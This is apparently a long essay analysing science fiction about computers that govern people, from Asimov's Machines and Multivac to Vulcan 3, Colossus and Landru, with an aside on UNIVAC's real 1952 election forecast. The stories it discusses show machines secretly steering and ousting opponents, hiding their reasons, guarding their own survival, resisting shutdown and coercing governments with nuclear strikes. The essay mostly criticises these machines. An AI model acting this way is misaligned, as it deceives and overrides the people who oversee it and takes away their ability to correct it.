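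Byerley then discovers that people connected with these cases belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful executives and engineers who don't want the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. His remedy is to outlaw the Society and dismiss its members from every responsible post. Applicants for executive and technical jobs would have to swear that they don't belong to it. He concedes that this involves "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties". American readers in 1950 knew similar oaths from their own country's search for communists. The harshest measure anyone proposes in the story thus comes from its chief politician. (An earlier story in the book leaves it uncertain whether he is secretly a robot.)

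### Susan Calvin's argument

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's veteran robot psychologist, tells Byerley that his ban won't work. She thinks the Machines are already dealing with the Society, and her reasoning runs as follows:

1. When an executive disobeys, the Machine treats his disobedience as data. It adjusts its next instructions so that what he does in defiance of them is what it wanted. Ignoring the Machine therefore cannot defeat it.
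2. The Machines work for everybody at once, so for them the First Law becomes a rule against harming humanity or, through inaction, letting humanity come to harm.
3. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the likeliest future cause of it is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore preserve themselves first.
4. They are accordingly moving their opponents out of positions of power, and doing each of them as little harm as possible.
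5. People would be unhappy to learn this, and it would hurt their pride, so the Machines won't explain.

### An executive who always adds ten per cent

Suppose a region needs 1,000 tons of steel and the executive in charge always makes 10% more than the Machine orders. If it orders 1,000 tons, he makes 1,100. After this happens a few times, the Machine divides 1,000 by 1.1 and orders about 909 tons. The executive adds his 10%, believing he has defied the Machine, and the region gets the 1,000 tons it needs.

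This works only if he is predictable. Suppose he adds nothing half the time and 20% the other half. His average is still 10%, but an order for 909 tons now produces either 909 or about 1,091, and no order can guarantee 1,000. If he makes 1,100 tons whatever the Machine orders, changing the order won't help. The Machine would have to reduce another mill's quota, send him less ore, or have him replaced. Dubarle had a similar difficulty in mind when he doubted that a governing machine would come soon. Calvin is right that a Machine can correct for a habit, but she goes too far in saying that nobody can disobey it.

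The Machine can also easily remove the executive by no longer correcting for his extra 10%. If it orders the 1,000 tons actually needed, he makes 1,100 as usual, and the surplus appears in the accounts under his name. The directors of World Steel may be losing control of the industry this way, although Asimov doesn't explain the method.

Villafranca seems to have been treated worse. If Calvin is right, he may well have been telling the truth when he said the Machine had changed its answer. His superiors settled the dispute by running his data through the Machine again.

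### From a human being to humanity

Asimov's original First Law protects each person separately, so a robot that obeyed it strictly could not ruin Vrasayana to benefit others, but Calvin's version permits that. Nobody in the story decided to change the law. Calvin infers the change from the work the Machines do, and her inference has some merit. Anyone who plans for a billion people will sometimes have to open one factory and let another close. If every option hurts somebody, a rule against hurting anybody gives no guidance, and the planner has to compare harms.

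But a planner who compares harms still has to consider what each person could lose. "Humanity" is easier to serve, because it can't object or say what it wants, and the Machine can define humanity's interests. Calvin says that a Machine harms an individual only minimally, and only to save a greater number. Vrasayana gets another job, with less pay and responsibility. The canal is more troubling, because a cave-in could easily have killed workers, and Ngoma only thinks he remembers that nobody died.

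Asimov returned to the wider rule in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where he called it the Zeroth Law and ranked it above the First.

### Self-preservation and silence

The wider rule also makes the Machines harder to switch off. Under the original Laws a robot's survival comes last, so a person could order it to shut down. But if humanity would come to harm without the Machines, their survival falls under the First Law and outranks obedience. Stoddard notices something similar in the humanoids, whose motto doesn't mention self-preservation but who can't serve unless they exist. Sledge designed the Central to defend its directive, whereas Asimov's Machines, if Calvin is right, worked out for themselves that they had to survive.

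It isn't clear that humanity would suffer as badly without the Machines as Calvin claims. Byerley agrees with her only reluctantly, and Ngoma has told him that the Tropics could do without their Machine, though perhaps less well and more slowly. Her claim becomes truer the longer the Machines rule, because people lose the habit of planning for themselves. This kind of dependence killed Vashti's neighbours in "The Machine Stops". Calvin also treats opposition to the Machines as a danger to them. The Society's members openly dislike the Machines and hate being "the Machine's office-boy", but people can campaign against a system without wrecking it. Removing everyone who distrusts the Machines would also remove the people most likely to notice when something has gone wrong.

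Calvin's evidence for a hidden plan is thin. All the suspicious cases involve the Society, but the Society recruits the heads of large companies, so a mishap in any large company has a fair chance of involving a member. Ching's explanation, that a more complicated economy wastes more, could account for some of the rest. Her best clue is the Machine's refusal to explain, which she takes to mean that it has an explanation and is withholding it. Silver had suggested that the Machine might lack enough data to answer, though he thought this unlikely, or that it couldn't give an answer which implied that it might harm someone.

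If the Machines make mistakes on purpose and keep their reasons secret, any mistake fits Calvin's theory. A Machine that had broken down would look to her like one with a very subtle plan. She admits she is guessing, but tells Byerley he had better rely on her guess.

### Did people ever have a say?

Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," Calvin answers, because people were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that they didn't understand. Byerley's own account of history supports her. Europeans fought for generations over whether the Habsburgs or the Bourbons should dominate the continent and whether it should be Catholic or Protestant. War settled neither question, and both stopped mattering once industry and nationalism had changed what people cared about, a change nobody had planned.

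Still, being subject to forces nobody controls is different from being controlled by someone else. The Machines can identify the people who resist them and arrange for them to lose their jobs, which a drought can't do to people digging wells. People have also studied the forces that affected them and gained some power over many of them. They can hardly do this with the Machines, which think faster than they do and won't disclose their reasons. Calvin's claim that humanity never had a say in its future is nearly true of most individuals, who have had little influence on history, but it is false of people acting together, who have abolished slavery in law and, in Calvin's own world, built the Machines.

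She then makes a much larger claim, that only the Machines know what is ultimately good for humanity. That good might be a farming society with fewer people, a caste system, or complete anarchy, and the Machines would lead everyone there without telling them. Nothing in her argument supports this. A computer can be superb at preventing shortages without being able to determine what people should do with abundance, just as someone else had to give Lange's planning computer its objective.

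Mackenzie has already explained that the Machines can't grade cotton. Experienced buyers do it by feeling a tuft, listening to it crackle and perhaps touching it with their tongues. Nobody knows exactly what they are detecting, so there are no data to give the Machine. Much of what makes a life good is at least as hard to quantify as the feel of cotton.

### Why the verdicts differ

Stoddard explains the opposite verdicts through politics. Both writers worked in the years after the New Deal, when the American government was expanding its role in the economy. Asimov's robots resemble public agencies as liberals saw them, serving the voters faithfully, while Williamson's resemble the same agencies as conservatives saw them, citing the public welfare to justify taking over everything. Stoddard observes that the humanoids carry out the classic socialist programme when they collect everyone's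 property.

This suits Williamson's story better than Asimov's. The Machines leave companies and competition in place (a competitor ruins Vrasayana), and Byerley thinks neither Adam Smith nor Karl Marx makes much sense any longer. Voters also cannot overrule the Machines, though in theory they could overrule a public agency.

Private life differs more obviously between the two stories. Ngoma lights a big cigar while he talks to Byerley, Madame Szegeczowska, who runs the European Region, puts out a cigarette, and Mackenzie drinks whisky. The humanoids, who disapprove of nicotine and ration alcohol, would have stopped this. The Machines' First Law forbids harm through inaction, so they ought to stop it too, and Asimov doesn't explain why they don't. Perhaps they calculate that people would resent losing their cigars more than they would benefit from it, a comparison the humanoids never make.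 Like Underhill, Asimov's characters have lost their share in collective decisions and the power to take back control, but unlike him they can still run their own lives, as people can under the Minds of Banks's Culture.

Both stories describe machines that control people's choices for their own good, which is a form of paternalism. The humanoids override those choices openly, while the Machines steer them in secret. Both treat unhappiness as a harm to prevent, so the humanoids perform brain surgery on people who are unhappy with the arrangement, and the Machines conceal enough of it to keep people from becoming unhappy.

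Asimov also gives most of the argument to Calvin, who tells a reporter at the start of *I, Robot* that robots are "a cleaner, better breed than we are". Byerley calls her conclusion horrible. She answers that it may be wonderful, and the story ends soon afterwards, which the Deseret News takes as an invitation to readers to decide for themselves. The reviewer at Asimov Reviews finds mostly "ennui and helplessness" in it. Because the main line of Asimov's future history doesn't include an Earth run by the Machines, the same reviewer guesses that they eventually turned themselves off for humanity's good, as the machine in Campbell's story had done. If so, the Society for Humanity was right, and the Machines had damaged its members' careers for reaching the same conclusion earlier.

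## Multivac: elections, crime forecasts and a computer that wants to die

Between 1955 and 1983 Asimov published more than a dozen stories about a giant computer named Multivac. Like the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict", it governs mainly by forecasting, but it forecasts votes and crimes as well as steel production. Asimov based the name on UNIVAC, a real computer that became famous on American television in November 1952. "UNIVAC" was short for Universal Automatic Computer, but Asimov wrote in his autobiography that he had thought it meant a machine with one vacuum tube, so he chose "Multivac" for a machine with many.

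### UNIVAC's election night

Polls in 1952 suggested a close presidential race between the Republican Dwight Eisenhower and the Democrat Adlai Stevenson. CBS arranged for UNIVAC to forecast the winner from the early returns. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the program used past elections to estimate how each city and county would vote, then measured how far the first counts differed from those estimates. It assumed that the remaining places would differ from their estimates in the same way. For example, if Eisenhower was doing six points better than expected in the counties already counted, UNIVAC would add about six points to his expected share elsewhere.

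The computer stayed in a Philadelphia factory. Viewers saw a dummy console in the New York studio, with lights that blinked using Christmas tree switches.

With about three million votes counted, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Eisenhower. Eyes of Generation's *Election Night* gives the forecast as 438 electoral votes to 93, with odds of 100 to 1 on an Eisenhower victory. The final result was 442 to 89. But viewers heard nothing about a landslide for hours. At 10:30 CBS reported a UNIVAC forecast of 28 states for Eisenhower and 20 for Stevenson, and an hour later it reported a forecast of 24 each.

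In the best-known version of the story, which Eyes of a Generation repeats, CBS's news chief scoffed at the landslide forecast and kept it off the air. *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting* (Shih) reports that the journalism professor Ira Chinoy, who reconstructed the broadcasts minute by minute, found that UNIVAC's own team was so surprised that it delayed sending the forecast to CBS. *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* (Bochannek, 2012) leaves open whether CBS or the team held it back. Chinoy's version is better documented, and the team had good reason to be nervous. Pollsters and newspapers had named the wrong winner in 1948, and now UNIVAC's forecast contradicted the polls on live television. After midnight Art Draper of Remington Rand, which made the computer, told viewers that it had been right and "we were wrong."

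Remington Rand then publicised the episode, according to the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024), and it became a fable about people who should have trusted a computer. The fable leaves out the 11:30 forecast of an even split, which UNIVAC replaced fifteen minutes later with odds of 100 to 1. It also exaggerates the computer's role. Chinoy's *Battle of the Brains* (2010) argues that the networks wanted computers largely to attract attention, and that human commentators still did most of the analysis. Officials still counted the ballots, so anyone could soon check the forecast against the votes.

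### "Franchise": one voter for a whole country

Asimov's "Franchise", published in the magazine *If* in August 1955, is set in November 2008, when officials no longer count everyone's votes. An old man named Matthew, who remembers real elections, tells his granddaughter that computers became able to predict the result from the first few votes, then from fewer and fewer, until Multivac needed only one. This year the voter is Matthew's son-in-law, Norman Muller, a department-store clerk in Indiana.

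Multivac has most of the economic and political information it needs to estimate which candidate would win. The economist Tyler Cowen's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) describes the rest as social influences that Multivac cannot measure. A government agent in the story calls them "imponderable attitudes of mind", according to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*. He tells Muller that Multivac has picked him as the most representative American, not as the smartest or the strongest.

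Muller answers questions for three hours while instruments record his body's reactions, which Multivac uses to measure how strongly he feels about each subject. Nobody asks him to choose between the candidates. Afterwards he remembers only one question, about the price of eggs, and he hadn't known the price.

There is some logic to choosing a single voter. If everyone's opinions lay on one line from left to right, and everyone voted for the nearer of two candidates, the candidate nearer to the person in the exact middle would win, because that person and everybody on one side make up a majority. Nobody else would need to be asked. The Forward compares Muller with the undecided voters whom pollsters and journalists pursue before American elections, and they pursue them for a similar reason. But Multivac can find the person in the middle only if it already has a lot of information about everyone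 else. Real opinions also don't lie on one line, since a man with average views on taxes may have unusual ones on war.

This system still does some of what elections do. If people became angry with a government, Multivac would presumably detect the anger and elect somebody else. But nobody can check the result. In an ordinary election, losing candidates accept defeat partly because their supporters can watch the count and demand a recount. UNIVAC's 1952 forecast could have been wrong about the 61 million votes that people cast for the two main candidates. Multivac's forecast replaces the votes, so there is no actual result for it to get wrong.

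Muller at first doesn't want the responsibility, but by the end he is proud that the nation has exercised its "free, untrammeled franchise" through him. Asimov is making fun of him here, since Muller has affected the election without deciding anything, much as a thermometer reading can cause a doctor to send a patient to hospital.

In *Lessons From Isaac Asimov's Multivac*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2017) reads the story as a warning that technocrats build ever more powerful systems for democracy while neglecting the habits and virtues of the citizens who use them. Her main examples are Twitter and Facebook, whose designers counted on users to be honest and fair-minded but did little to help them become so.

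Muller fits her argument well, since he has never needed to form an opinion about how the country should be run. Multivac differs from a social network, though, because it can work without good citizens. It can measure prejudice and ignorance as accurately as any other attitude, then elect a government to match. People who never vote also have less reason to inform themselves, so the opinions it measures would probably get worse over time.

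### "All the Troubles of the World": a forecast that causes the crime

Multivac is half a mile long in "Franchise", but in Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) it fills Washington and extends into every town on Earth. It directs the world's economy and keeps a file on each of four billion people. Every day it uses these files to predict what people will do the next day, and sends the authorities a list of likely crimes with a probability for each.

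The files contain nearly everything. At eighteen, citizens begin reporting to Multivac every year on their most secret thoughts and actions. Lying is useless because a false answer won't fit the pattern of the others. In return, citizens get peace, prosperity and a booth near home where they can ask Multivac about any personal problem, though it adds their questions to their files. The clerk who runs the Baltimore booths thinks people needed this personal benefit to make up for their lost privacy.

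For most crimes the system works gently. A Baltimore woman, Mrs. Manners, remembers a bank employee who was thinking of taking fifty thousand dollars. The authorities phoned and told him to leave the money alone, and he did. As people learn that Multivac will foresee their crimes, fewer of them plan any. Bernard Gulliman, who is serving a one-year term as head of the Central Board of Corrections, hopes to be the first chairman to finish a term without a murder. Lesser crimes are harder to prevent, and about 30% of the forecast wife-beatings still happen.

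A forecast used in this way is very hard to test. If the bank employee leaves the money alone, the authorities can credit the phone call, but he might have lost his nerve anyway. The authorities also act on low probabilities. Both murders on one day's list have a probability under 15%, so if officials watched a hundred such suspects, at least 85 would be people who weren't going to kill anyone. The Sibyl System in the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* also judges people by what they might do.

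Gulliman's co-ordinator, Ali Othman, has kept one crime off Gulliman's copy of the list because he thinks a politician would only make things worse. Multivac has reported a 12.3% probability that somebody will destroy it, and the report points to Mrs. Manners's husband, Joseph, a mild man who swears he is planning nothing. Othman puts him under observation and then under house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3%. When officers take him away, it reaches 22.4%. Joseph protests that the law forbids arresting a man who hasn't done anything. His elder son, who has just become an adult, says that Multivac doesn't make mistakes and suggests that his father may have a subconscious grudge.

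Othman has the wrong member of the family, because Multivac files children under their parents and the forecast concerns Joseph's younger son, Ben, who is sixteen. Ben slips out of the house, goes to a booth and asks Multivac how he can help his father, with no intention of destroying anything. Multivac sends him to Washington with instructions for getting past the guards and moving a small lever when a light turns red. Moving the lever would burn out enough circuits to need a month's repairs. The probability drops to 19.6% after Othman realises his mistake and orders a search for Ben, and is below 4% shortly before two men seize Ben at the controls.

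Asimov doesn't explain how Multivac arrives at these figures, but a simple calculation can reproduce the first three. Ben goes to the booth only because officers have arrested his father. The probability of the crime is therefore the probability of the arrest multiplied by the probability that Ben will reach the lever if the arrest happens. Suppose the second probability is 22.4%. If Multivac initially puts the probability of arrest at 55%, the probability of the crime is 0.55 × 0.224, or 12.3%. House arrest makes a full arrest more likely, and if that probability rises to just over 77%, the result is 17.3%. Once officers have taken Joseph away, the arrest is certain and the figure is 22.4%.

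Multivac's figure is the probability of the crime given everything it expects people to do, including what Othman will do. Othman treats it as the chance that Manners will commit the crime if the authorities leave him alone. The rising probability should have made him suspect that his precautions were helping to cause the crime, but he and his assistant discuss accomplices instead. Dubarle had doubted that a machine could govern by forecast, because people would react to each result, but Multivac relies on that reaction.

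Othman works out that Multivac arranged the affair. It chose the Manners family because Ben looks just like a page who works for a Dr. Trumbull and could get past the guards in his place. The plan failed because Multivac's old instructions still required it to report the rising probability and record its answer to Ben. Othman expects it to learn to hide such information. The authorities would then have no warning, since Multivac is their only source of information about its intentions.

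They can't switch Multivac off first, because Gulliman believes that even a short stoppage would bring down the government and the economy. He has been planning to have it forecast diseases too. Othman thinks it has become something like a living creature, exhausted after fifty years of other people's troubles. With Gulliman's permission, he asks it what it wants more than anything else, which nobody has asked before. The answer comes out on a card: "I want to die."

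Butler expected machines to look after people because they would need people to keep them running, but a machine that wants to stop running has no such reason. Calvin thought the Machines would protect themselves for humanity's sake, but this Multivac tries to destroy itself even though people would suffer at least as much without it.

### "The Machine That Won the War": Multivac gets the credit

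In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), everybody believes that Multivac has directed Earth's victory over an alien enemy. In *Dystopian Visions*, Freedman (2024) recounts how three of the men responsible confess to one another. John Henderson didn't trust the data he was supposed to feed in, so he altered them by guesswork. Max Jablonsky, who interpreted the output, knew that Multivac wasn't working properly. He corrected its results by intuition, as Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) explains. Lamar Swift, who made the final decisions, calls what reached him a "manmade interpretation of manmade data". He ignored it and tossed a coin whenever a decision was especially hard.

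This Multivac doesn't govern, since Swift would have done the same things whatever it calculated. The public can't know this because the men kept their corrections secret even from one another. People may well trust the computer with the next war, on much weaker evidence than Remington Rand had in 1952.

Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) argues that the coin and the computer serve the same purpose, allowing Swift to avoid responsibility for hard decisions. That is largely fair, because he says the coin lifts the load from an executive's shoulders, but he still had to decide which questions to leave to it and what heads would mean. A better argument for the coin, which Swift doesn't make, is that an enemy with good computers might predict a careful commander's decisions but couldn't predict a coin toss.

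### "The Last Question" and the changing Multivac

Asimov never settled on one version of Multivac. It is an election computer in one story and an unreliable military computer in another, and its size and powers change to suit the plot. His attitude toward it also varies. "Franchise" is satire, but in "All the Troubles of the World" he invites pity for the computer, and in the war story he mocks anyone who would believe in it. In 1956, between the first two stories, he wrote about it almost reverently.

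In Asimov's *The Last Question*, two drunken technicians bet five dollars in 2061 on whether anyone can stop the universe from running down. They ask Multivac, which lacks the data to answer. People put the same question to its successors for ten trillion years, while the computers come to design their own replacements without human help. A father who gets the usual reply tells his frightened children that the computer will take care of everything. Near the end, humanity's merged mind tells the latest machine to collect more data and says, "We shall wait." The machine finds the answer after the last human mind has fused with it, and makes a new universe by saying "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" Asimov treats this as a triumph, although humans only kept asking the question and left the machines to answer it.

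### "The Life and Times of Multivac": getting rid of it

By 1975 Asimov was less sure that anyone should wait. "The Life and Times of Multivac" appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* on 5 January that year and, according to Inventaire, was the first fiction the newspaper commissioned. In a preface, Asimov (1975) explains that emotions and side issues obscure any argument about man and machine in the present, so he moves it several centuries into the future, where the problem is "stark and simple".

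In *The Life and Times of Multivac*, as reprinted in Creative Computing (1976), catastrophes have killed nearly everyone. Computers saved the survivors and went on improving themselves until they merged into Multivac, which now keeps five million people in perfect comfort with millions of robots. People may live as they like unless Multivac decides that their choice reduces human happiness, but they need permission to have children or take up a life's work. Multivac is also the judge, and it has just convicted Simon Hines of attacking one of its outlets and suspended his permission to work for two years. Ronald Bakst, an old man who designs mathematical games, testified against him.

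Fourteen people who call themselves the Congress meet to discuss freedom. Multivac lets them say whatever they like because talk doesn't threaten it. It prevents or punishes only acts. Forster's Machine threatened heretics with expulsion, but Multivac is secure enough not to threaten its critics. Its tolerance may protect it, since people who can complain freely may feel they are already doing something. Bakst has left the Congress because he thinks it can only talk.

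Noreen, who has lived with Bakst for five years, leaves him over his testimony. When he reminds her that people now live long, secure and happy lives, she replies that they live "worthlessly". She doesn't want the twentieth century back, but thinks people could run the robots, farms and factories themselves, well enough at first and better with practice. Bakst says that they can choose any work they like, and she answers that they can do so only as long as it is unimportant. This objection is the hardest to answer, because Multivac could not give people important work without giving up some of its own.

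Bakst secretly agrees with her. He testified and broke with the Congress to win Multivac's trust. Multivac had ignored the Congress because talk was harmless, but Bakst then weakens it by bringing it a problem about combinations of human genes. Multivac objects that listing them all would take longer than the universe will last, so Bakst suggests working only with the more probable ones, saying he wants to breed a more contented humanity. Multivac exists to make people happy, and nothing would make them happier than accepting Multivac, so it devotes more and more of its capacity to the problem and runs the world with what is left.

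He also knows where to strike, because he has studied Multivac's network as a mathematical game and concluded that, under the right conditions, the failure of one joint will overload others until the whole system collapses. For example, if four cables each carry 75 units and can bear 90, and one fails, the other three must carry 100 each to share its load, so they fail too. If each cable had carried only 60 units, the remaining three would carry 80 and survive. Bakst goes too far when he claims that every network must have such a weak point, however much spare capacity its designers add, but in Asimov's story he is right about Multivac.

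The crucial joint is in Denver, behind electronic and robot guards. In Creative Computing's text, Bakst strolls towards it while explaining himself to images of the fourteen members of the Congress, who have accused him of helping to breed slaves. Multivac is too busy to notice the conversation and trusts him enough to let him approach. He pulls the joint apart. The computer's soft sound stops, the robots in the distance go on working, and nobody comes to arrest him.

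His plan was very risky, because if Multivac had solved the genetic problem first, it could have made its rule permanent by breeding people who would never object. He also did not ask the five million whether they wanted to lose the system that kept them alive. Fandom's *The Life and Times of Multivac* credits him with freeing humanity "single-handedly", but the fact that he acted alone is also a fair objection to what he did. He had to keep the plan secret, since Multivac would have stopped any open attempt, but this meant that he made the largest decision of everyone's lives for them, much as Multivac had been doing.

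Bakst tells the Congress that Multivac cannot be rebuilt and that he has given them their freedom. The fourteen images stare at him. They may be afraid of what they now have to do, or may never have expected anyone to take their speeches seriously. He reminds them that they have talked of freedom, then asks, less certainly, "Isn't that what you want?" No one answers, including Noreen, who had told him that people would manage well enough.

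## Computers that take command: Vulcan's Hammer, Colossus and Star Trek

Unlike Multivac, which trusts Bakst enough to let him walk up to its crucial joint, the computers in Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) trust hardly anybody, and both can kill. Governments willingly give them power because they fear war, and some of the officials who work with them later try to take it back. In two *Star Trek* episodes from 1967, strangers free the people instead. In each, Captain Kirk of the starship *Enterprise* destroys a computer that has run a planet for thousands of years, within a day or two of landing there.

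### Unity and Vulcan 3

*Vulcan's Hammer* is set in 2029, after a war that left most of the planet in ruins. The survivors believed that another war would destroy mankind, so they formed a world government called Unity. But the people in Unity might still bring their old hatreds into it. Kanjing He (2025), in *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick’s Vulcan’s Hammer*, quotes the novel's answer, which is that machines could calculate objectively, without "the poisoning bias of self-interest". The great computers had previously only given advice, but Unity gave them absolute power over national governments in major policy. By 2029 the law leaves all such policy to the newest computer, Vulcan 3.

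The founders assumed that a computer has no interests of its own. Vulcan 2, the previous model, deduces that its successor, Vulcan 3, will develop something like the survival drive of a living creature. It secretly starts a rebel movement, the Healers, which is the first to resist Vulcan 3.

Jason Dill, Unity's Managing Director, answers only to Vulcan 3, and only he may go near it. The regional directors send it questions on forms that go through Dill. William Barris, the director for North America, has asked what to do about the Healers and has waited so long that he suspects Dill of hiding the reply. In fact, Dill has withheld the question. On Vulcan 2's advice, he has kept all information about the Healers from Vulcan 3, for fear that it would order their mass execution.

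Dill has no legal power to overrule the computer, but he can limit it by choosing what it knows. Henderson did much the same when he altered Multivac's data in "The Machine That Won the War". Dill's motive is better than Barris suspects, but his method depends on one man whom nobody supervises, and it keeps the other directors as ignorant as the computer.

It also fails, because Vulcan 3 can reason about what is missing. It works out from general principles of history that some social conflict must be developing, and Dill starts to sweat when it tells him that people with little property care more about gain than about security. A missing fact can be as easy to notice as a false figure would be for Asimov's Machines. Suppose the reports from one district show damaged offices, extra police and officials asking for transfers, but never mention a cause. A good analyst would conclude that somebody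 had removed the cause, and would wonder whether it was the person who compiles the reports.

Vulcan 3 builds flying devices called "hammers" to collect information for itself, and later arms them. One kills a schoolteacher, another tries to kill Father Fields, who leads the Healers, and at least one wrecks Vulcan 2. Dill's secrecy has probably made matters worse, since Vulcan 3 would have had less need for spies if it had received honest reports. But honest reports might have led to the massacre he was trying to prevent.

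At a council in Geneva, Dill's opponents charge him with treason for withholding data, and he dies in the fighting that breaks out. The charge is legally sound, because once the law gives Vulcan 3 control of all policy, an official who tries to correct the computer is betraying the state, however good his reasons.

### Is Vulcan 3 a panopticon?

Kanjing He compares this world to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison whose inspector can see every cell without being seen. The comparison rests largely on the hammers, which watch people secretly. But Bentham's prisoners behave because they know the inspector might be looking at any moment. Surveillance that nobody suspects can catch rebels, but it can't frighten people into obedience, and Dill doesn't know that the hammers exist. When he glimpses one in a dark corridor, he takes it for a bat or a bird.

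A classroom scene supports the comparison better. A girl named Marion Fields asks the visiting Dill whether he is ashamed to let a machine tell him what to do. Her teacher, Mrs. Parker, is terrified and expects to lose her job and perhaps to have to "volunteer" for rehabilitation. Mrs. Parker already watches herself and her pupils on Unity's behalf, so Unity doesn't need a hammer in the room.

After the council, the directors split over whether to support Vulcan 3. Barris joins the Healers and plans an attack with three fast cruisers and a hundred skilled men, who will have about ten minutes inside the fortress to succeed. They get through a swarm of hammers, and a bomb destroys the computer. The attack is possible because Vulcan 3 still governs largely through human officials, some of whom command ships and are willing to change sides. As Kanjing He notes, destroying one computer doesn't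 stop anybody from building a better one. Dick's characters would also have to deal with the fear of war that made their grandparents want such a computer.

### How Colossus gets the missiles

The officials in Jones's *Colossus* have much less room to act. The novel takes place in the 1990s, when the United States of North America has built a computer to control its nuclear weapons. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden. The handover has four steps, and at each one a precaution or a reasonable-looking request removes a way of correcting the computer later.

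In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the builders seal Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains and give it its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. These defences stop an enemy from cutting off its power, but they also stop its own engineers from doing so, even if they find a serious fault.

Second, the government gives Colossus irrevocable control of the missiles. This protects the country from a president who panics, and it also strengthens deterrence. Suppose an enemy destroys one city and threatens the rest. Retaliating would not bring the city back and might lead to the loss of the others, so a sensible president might hold back, and an enemy who expected this might risk the attack. If nobody can restrain the computer, the enemy has to expect retaliation. If the President kept a secret switch to stop Colossus, an enemy who learned of it could hope he would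 use it. The threat works best when nobody can call it off, but that also means nobody can stop Colossus when it is wrong. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirized this logic.

Third, Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. Forbin thinks the request fits Colossus's defensive mission, and in the film the President hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. Both governments agree. The computers begin with simple arithmetic and are soon exchanging theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for anyone to follow. Once they cooperate, neither country can use its own computer against the other's, which had been its only possible remedy.

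Fourth, the leaders cut the link and learn that the computers can punish them for it. Each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the leaders restore the link, which they do. In the novel, the computers then destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, one missile gets through and destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. These lies prevent panic, but they keep the public from learning that anything needs correcting.

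Sledge made a similar mistake in "With Folded Hands", when he protected the humanoids' directive so well that he couldn't repair it himself. Forbin's government had less excuse, because it could have divided the job. Colossus could have detected attacks and recommended a response while people in several places held the means to launch. This would have been slower, which matters when missiles take half an hour to arrive, and it would have brought back the human weakness the project was meant to remove. But Colossus couldn't have destroyed Los Angeles on its own.

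### Disarming Colossus in secret

Colossus can't build anything, service a missile or shoot a man, so it makes governments do these things by threatening their cities. Soviet agents kill Guardian's creator, whom the computers consider redundant; in the film, they do so to prevent a missile strike on Moscow. Wiener wrote that Butler's machines use men as their organs, and this is almost literally true of Colossus.

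Forbin sees that this dependence on people is also a weakness. Technicians have to maintain the missiles, so they could disable the warheads while pretending to service them. Colossus watches him constantly, so he persuades it that he and his colleague Cleo Markham are lovers who need privacy, and he arranges the plot through her. In the film, the American and Soviet governments expect disabling the warheads to take three years.

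The odds are poor even if the technicians are very careful. Suppose there are 1,000 missiles and each substitution has a 99.9% chance of escaping notice. The chance that all of them do is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the chance for each missile is 99%, the overall chance is less than one in 20,000. Partial success isn't much use either, since Colossus could hold the world hostage with fifty missiles almost as well as with a thousand.

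Colossus notices the sabotage. In the novel, it detonates a tampered warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. In the film, it detonates two missiles in their silos during a worldwide broadcast, having already ordered the execution of the programmers who tried to overload it. Every failed attempt at correction therefore kills people, mostly people who had no part in it. Forbin has to weigh a small chance of freeing everyone against a large chance of causing a city's destruction. The punishments are presumably meant to make people stop trying, and anyone in his position might reasonably do so.

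### "Never!" and "Never?"

The film's Colossus offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead". It says that freedom is an illusion and that people are better off under a machine than under one another. Part of its argument is hard to dismiss, since the governments it replaces had spent years preparing to destroy each other's cities. Colossus has also done its job of preventing war. Wiener's warning about machines that grant wishes literally applies, because nobody specified that people should stay in charge while it did so.

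Both versions end with Colossus in control and planning an even better computer, for which it will clear the inhabitants from an island (the Isle of Wight in the novel, Crete in the film). Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it. In the film he answers "Never!", and the audience can admire his defiance, although he has no plan left. In the novel, Jones follows "Never!" with "Never?"

The question mark makes the novel's ending bleaker. Forbin's love was the one thing Colossus could not command, and now he, or perhaps the narrator, isn't sure that he will keep refusing it. Colossus can also do a great deal to make its prediction come true, since it controls where Forbin lives and whom he sees. If he does come to love it, his love will be hardly better evidence in its favour than the smiles of the humanoids' patients.

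In Jones's sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), Martians help to defeat Colossus by immobilising it, then explain that they want half of the Earth's oxygen. Taking it would kill nearly a quarter of the population. This is outside intervention in a machine-run society, and Forbin's people have no more say in the Martians' plans than they had in the computer's.

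### Landru and Vaal

In *Star Trek*, Captain Kirk and his crew serve the Federation, an alliance of planets whose Prime Directive forbids them to interfere with other societies (it is unrelated to the humanoids' motto of the same name). Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated* notes that the rule first appears in "The Return of the Archons", an episode in which Kirk sets it aside.

In that episode, the *Enterprise* is looking for a ship that disappeared at the planet Beta III a century earlier. Reactor's *The Return of the Archons* quotes the ruler, Landru, describing "a world without hate, without fear, without conflict". The people belong to "the Body" and walk about with vacant smiles. Robed Lawgivers kill an old man for mocking them and take anyone who is not of the Body to a chamber where a machine alters their mind. When the *Enterprise*'s doctor, McCoy, comes out of the chamber,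 he talks happily about peace and raises the alarm against his own friends.

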